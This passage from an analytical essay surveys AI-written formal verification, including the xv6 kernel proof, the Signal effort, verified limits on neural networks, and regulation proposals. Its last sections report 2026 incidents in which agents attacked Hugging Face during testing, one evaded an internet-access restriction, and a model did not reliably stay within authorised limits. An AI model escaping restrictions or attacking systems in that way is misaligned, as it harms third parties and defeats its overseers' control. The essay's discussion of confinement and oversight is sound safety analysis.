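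Results from 2026 depend heavily on how researchers use the models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran part of the Lean test with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 came first with 24.6%, and the newer American models gained only 0.7 to 4 points over their predecessors. On Verina, another set of Lean tasks, the best model in a mid-2025 trial produced a successful proof 3.6% of the time with one attempt per task, according to *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). *WybeCoder* (2026) raised the score on Verina from 15% to 55% on a small computing budget by changing the proof method, and found no plateau as the budget grew. (Its score also counts proofs that a task is impossible.)

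*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) translated 43 real software projects into Lean, with an average of 63 specifications each, and tested whether coding agents could write the code and proofs for a whole project in 90 minutes. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of all specifications and completed 27 projects. Its failures clustered in projects where many proofs depended on the same few facts, which it had not discovered. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 projects and was often still writing proofs when its time ran out.

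### A kernel in 102 days

The best evidence that AI has changed how much work verification takes comes from xv6, a small operating system for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its 6,657-line kernel in 102 days, including the time to build their proof framework. AI agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of proof and supporting definitions, about 190 for each line of the kernel. The researchers devised the overall plan, helped design the intermediate specifications, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as the paper.

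The researchers' main theorem covers what appears on the screen. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in reply, even with eight processors running at once and power failures at any moment. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the processor. Whenever the researchers changed and recompiled the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

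The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents per line of kernel code. Labour cost more. If both researchers worked full time at the same cost as Klein's team, roughly $290,000 per person-year, the total comes to about $25 per line, compared with nearly $350 for seL4.

The two proofs differ too much for an exact comparison. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that the computer ever responds, or that one program cannot read another's secrets. They are also leading experts, and a less experienced team might have taken far longer. But their proof covers multiple processors and hardware details, both of which the original seL4 proof left out. In April 2025, Heiser did not expect anybody to verify a system truly like seL4 at much lower cost anytime soon. He might not accept a teaching system like xv6 as a counterexample, but the xv6 proof at least makes his forecast look doubtful.

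Specialised proof software seems less necessary than it was. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex outperform systems built specifically for proofs in the language Rocq (formerly Coq).

### Signal

A commercial product is harder to verify because it is larger and keeps changing. In November 2025, Tegmark said his team was verifying Signal, which would become the first formally verified messaging app. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean announced a public effort to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust implementation. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes the goal as also including the app.

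The work on Signal so far concerns its cryptography. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* reports proofs that the code for one component, which protects messages against future quantum computers, never crashes, computes the right result, and doesn't leak secrets through its timing. The Beneficial AI Foundation is verifying a library for another part of Signal's encryption. Slides by Tegmark (2026) list work on individual functions, such as multiplying polynomials and converting them to bytes. Nobody seems to have announced a proof of the complete app.

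Cryptography suits verification because published standards define the right answers. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes agents writing proofs for two such standards. The rest of a messaging app has fewer precise requirements.

### The labour that remains

AI can also write specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) does this for C programs at an average of 28 minutes and 62 cents each. One team spent five months specifying and verifying a program that reads security certificates, though that program was probably much more work than the average one in the *SpecAgent* test. Somebody still has to check that the specification expresses what people want. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, only known test cases, trials with other software and human review revealed the defects that remained after proof.

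The size of this remaining job depends on the theorem. The specifications for individual functions in xv6 run to 85,030 lines, far more than the kernel itself. But a person has to examine only the main theorem and the model of the hardware, because the proof checker confirms that the function specifications lead to that theorem. There is no comparably short statement for a program that drafts contracts.

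*Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) put the cost of verified software within a factor of two or three of the cost of ordinary software. AI has since made both proofs and unverified code cheaper, so verified software may remain more expensive.

### Running speed

A proof doesn't slow a program down, because the computer doesn't run it. But the program may be slower if its developers choose a simple algorithm because it is easier to prove correct. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a project's algorithm with a simpler but less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications for the simpler versions, but only 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. The CompCert compiler has a similar problem, because each of its optimisations needs its own proof. In Leroy's 2009 tests, programs compiled with CompCert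 ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, at its second optimisation level.

Proof can also make code faster, because programmers can try risky optimisations without worrying about introducing errors. Mozilla put verified code for one encryption method into Firefox in 2017 and reported that it was about 20% faster than the old code on 64-bit computers. Amazon said in 2024 that new, verified code let one of its chips produce 33 to 94% more digital signatures per second, depending on key length.

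Amazon's cloud service also has a verified program that decides whether each request is allowed. Engineers spent four years writing it in Dafny and proving that it gives the same answers as a formal description of the old program's behaviour. It handles about a billion requests a second, and customers saw a threefold improvement in speed when it replaced the old program in 2024. Any careful rewrite would probably have produced some of that gain, but these examples support Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that verification needn't slow software down, at least for tasks with a known algorithm.

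### Lost performance and delay

More labour can produce a proof, but only for a program that someone knows how to write. The best programs for choosing between two chatbot answers made about 50% more errors than GPT-5, and no program without a neural network seems to come close to a network at open-ended conversation. This gap in performance could grow as AI improves, because the networks would improve too.

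Delay would matter even if AI could eventually turn everything a network knows into code. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, using the time a skilled person needs. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later gave figures of about four months. If the length doubles every *T* months and extracting and proving the code takes *D* months, the code trails the newest network by a factor of

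2^(*D*/*T*).

If *D* is 12 and *T* is 4, the delay spans three doublings, or a factor of 8. When the newest network can do 16-hour tasks, the newest verified code can do 2-hour tasks. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the trend continues and that the code is delayed but loses no capability. If the work took 102 days, as it did for xv6, the factor would be about 1.8, but verifying an existing kernel doesn't involve extracting anything from a network.

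The delay also matters less for tasks such as payroll, where a program that is correct today doesn't get worse when a better network appears. It matters most in competitive fields such as computer security, where an attacker with the newest network might face a defence based on one from a year earlier.

### Networks that act within verified limits

A common compromise lets a neural network handle perception, language and planning, while a small piece of verified code limits what the network can do. Control engineers have used a version of this approach since the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers understand fully, and a monitor that switches between them. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on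 the older 747's.

The proof starts with the set *R* of all states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor passes on a command from the complex controller only if every state that could follow is in *R*. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and, by definition, keeps the system in *R*. A system that starts in *R* therefore stays in *R*, whatever commands the complex controller gives.

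Suppose a network controls a pump that fills a 1,000-litre tank. The pump adds at most 20 litres a second and takes up to three seconds to stop. Verified code checks the level every second and shuts off the pump if the tank holds more than 920 litres. If a check finds 920 litres or less, the tank will hold at most 940 at the next check. The pump can add at most another 60 while it stops, so the tank can't overflow. A faulty network could still leave the tank empty, since the specification covers only overflowing.

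This guarantee doesn't depend on the network, because a simple gauge measures the water level. If a second network estimated the level from a camera image instead, the guarantee would hold only if that estimate was accurate enough. Verified limits therefore protect better against a network's poor decisions than against errors in perception.

Systems that interpret language have the same weakness. Verified code might restrict an office assistant based on a language model to paying approved suppliers, and no more than $5,000 a day in total. If the assistant misreads "don't pay Smith until the goods arrive" and tries to pay Smith, an approved supplier, at once, the code will allow any payment within the daily limit. The company still knows that the assistant can't pay out more than $5,000 that day or pay anyone who isn't on the list.

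Limiting what an untrusted program can do can be much cheaper than verifying it. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to either of two classified networks but must never let information pass between them. Copies of Linux, each with about a million lines of unverified code, handle the traffic. Whenever the user switches networks, a trusted program of about 2,000 lines shuts down one copy, wipes everything that copy could have stored, and starts a new one. At $350 per line, verifying the trusted program would cost about $700,000, compared with $350 million for one copy of Linux. When Klein described the device, his team had built it but had not finished the proof.

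The xv6 theorem also covers unverified programs. A user can run one in a restricted mode, and the theorem guarantees that it can't corrupt the kernel or change any file it wasn't given access to. But the theorem doesn't limit what the program prints on the screen. If that program were an AI, it could still lie to the user or persuade them to do something harmful.

This compromise keeps most of a network's performance, because the verified code intervenes only when a command would break a limit. It does not meet the strict version of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, but it is close to their looser suggestion of a safety proof for each action.

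### The remaining risk, and the loop

Hatfield-Dodds says somebody still has to deal with the risks of the residual tasks. These are likely to include the tasks that worry safety researchers most, such as persuading people and making long plans in unfamiliar situations. Verifying the payroll software makes a network that does these things safer only by removing bugs the network might exploit.

The guardrails that Tegmark and Omohundro propose around laboratories, weapons and computer chips could reduce these risks, but only for harms that someone can specify. Tegmark also expects AI to turn a growing share of what it learns into code, but there is little evidence for that so far.

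Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a trivial loop can turn a tool into an agent, and doesn't think verification helps. Tegmark wants "controllable tool AI", which could help cure cancer without acting on its own. But a user can ask such a tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, carry out those commands, and ask again.

When other code calls a verified program repeatedly, a limit on each answer may not limit the combined effect, so the specification should cover everything the program has done so far. Suppose a verified payment program never sends more than $100 at a time. A loop that calls it 1,000 times can send $100,000 without violating the specification. If the program instead keeps a running total *s* of what it has sent and makes a payment *a* only when *s* + *a* ≤ 100, no loop can make it send more than $100 in total.

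That covers a program that controls its own actions. A general planning tool only gives advice, and its user can connect it to a robot that has no verified limits. Tegmark and Omohundro would require proofs for the robot too, and for any code that runs on powerful chips. This could stop the tool from driving an unverified robot, but only if nearly all such hardware enforced the requirement.

### Rules that bind everyone

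Tegmark and Omohundro compare their rule with drug regulation, which requires a company to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a new medicine. Drug companies accept years of delay partly because their competitors face the same requirement. Similarly, if nobody may run unverified networks, verified code doesn't have to perform as well as they do.

The case for such a rule is strongest when an accident could cause more damage than the company responsible could pay for. As an example with invented figures, suppose a network earns a company $10 million a year but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident with $10 billion in damage, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. Suppose also that verified code would earn $8 million a year and prevent the accident. Society would be better off with the code. But if the company has only $500 million to lose, its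 own expected loss is $500,000 a year, so it will choose the network. Companies left to choose for themselves could therefore favour networks even if verified code were better overall.

Performance would still affect whether the rule survived, because the more valuable the work that only networks can do, the more a company or country gains by breaking the rule. Powerful chips without the required checks are already in use worldwide.

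The comparison with medicine also supports a weaker rule, under which regulators could allow a network that had passed demanding tests even if nobody could explain or verify it. The FDA relies mainly on clinical trials and has approved drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood. Tegmark and Omohundro reject this rule because a hostile and highly intelligent system might find the one case the tests missed.

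The rule also needs strong specifications. If the hardware required only a proof of memory safety, it would still run a neural network rewritten in C. To exclude dangerous networks, regulators would have to require properties that can be proved of useful programs but not of these networks.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of the agents' hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were still in testing, so a rule that covered only deployed systems would not have stopped them. A proposal to use powerful networks to discover algorithms must include a way to confine them while they work.

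Developers then accepted some delays. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, after an agent evaded a restriction on internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

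These decisions suggest that developers will sometimes give up performance or revenue for safety. But they gave up far less than verified code might require. If abilities double every four months, developers who pause for two weeks miss a gain of about 8%, while those delayed by a year miss an eightfold gain. The pauses also followed visible failures, and the companies meant to resume work on networks, not replace them with verified code.

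Competition still limits what developers will promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, which would bind its rivals too. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits, but it does not require software verification.
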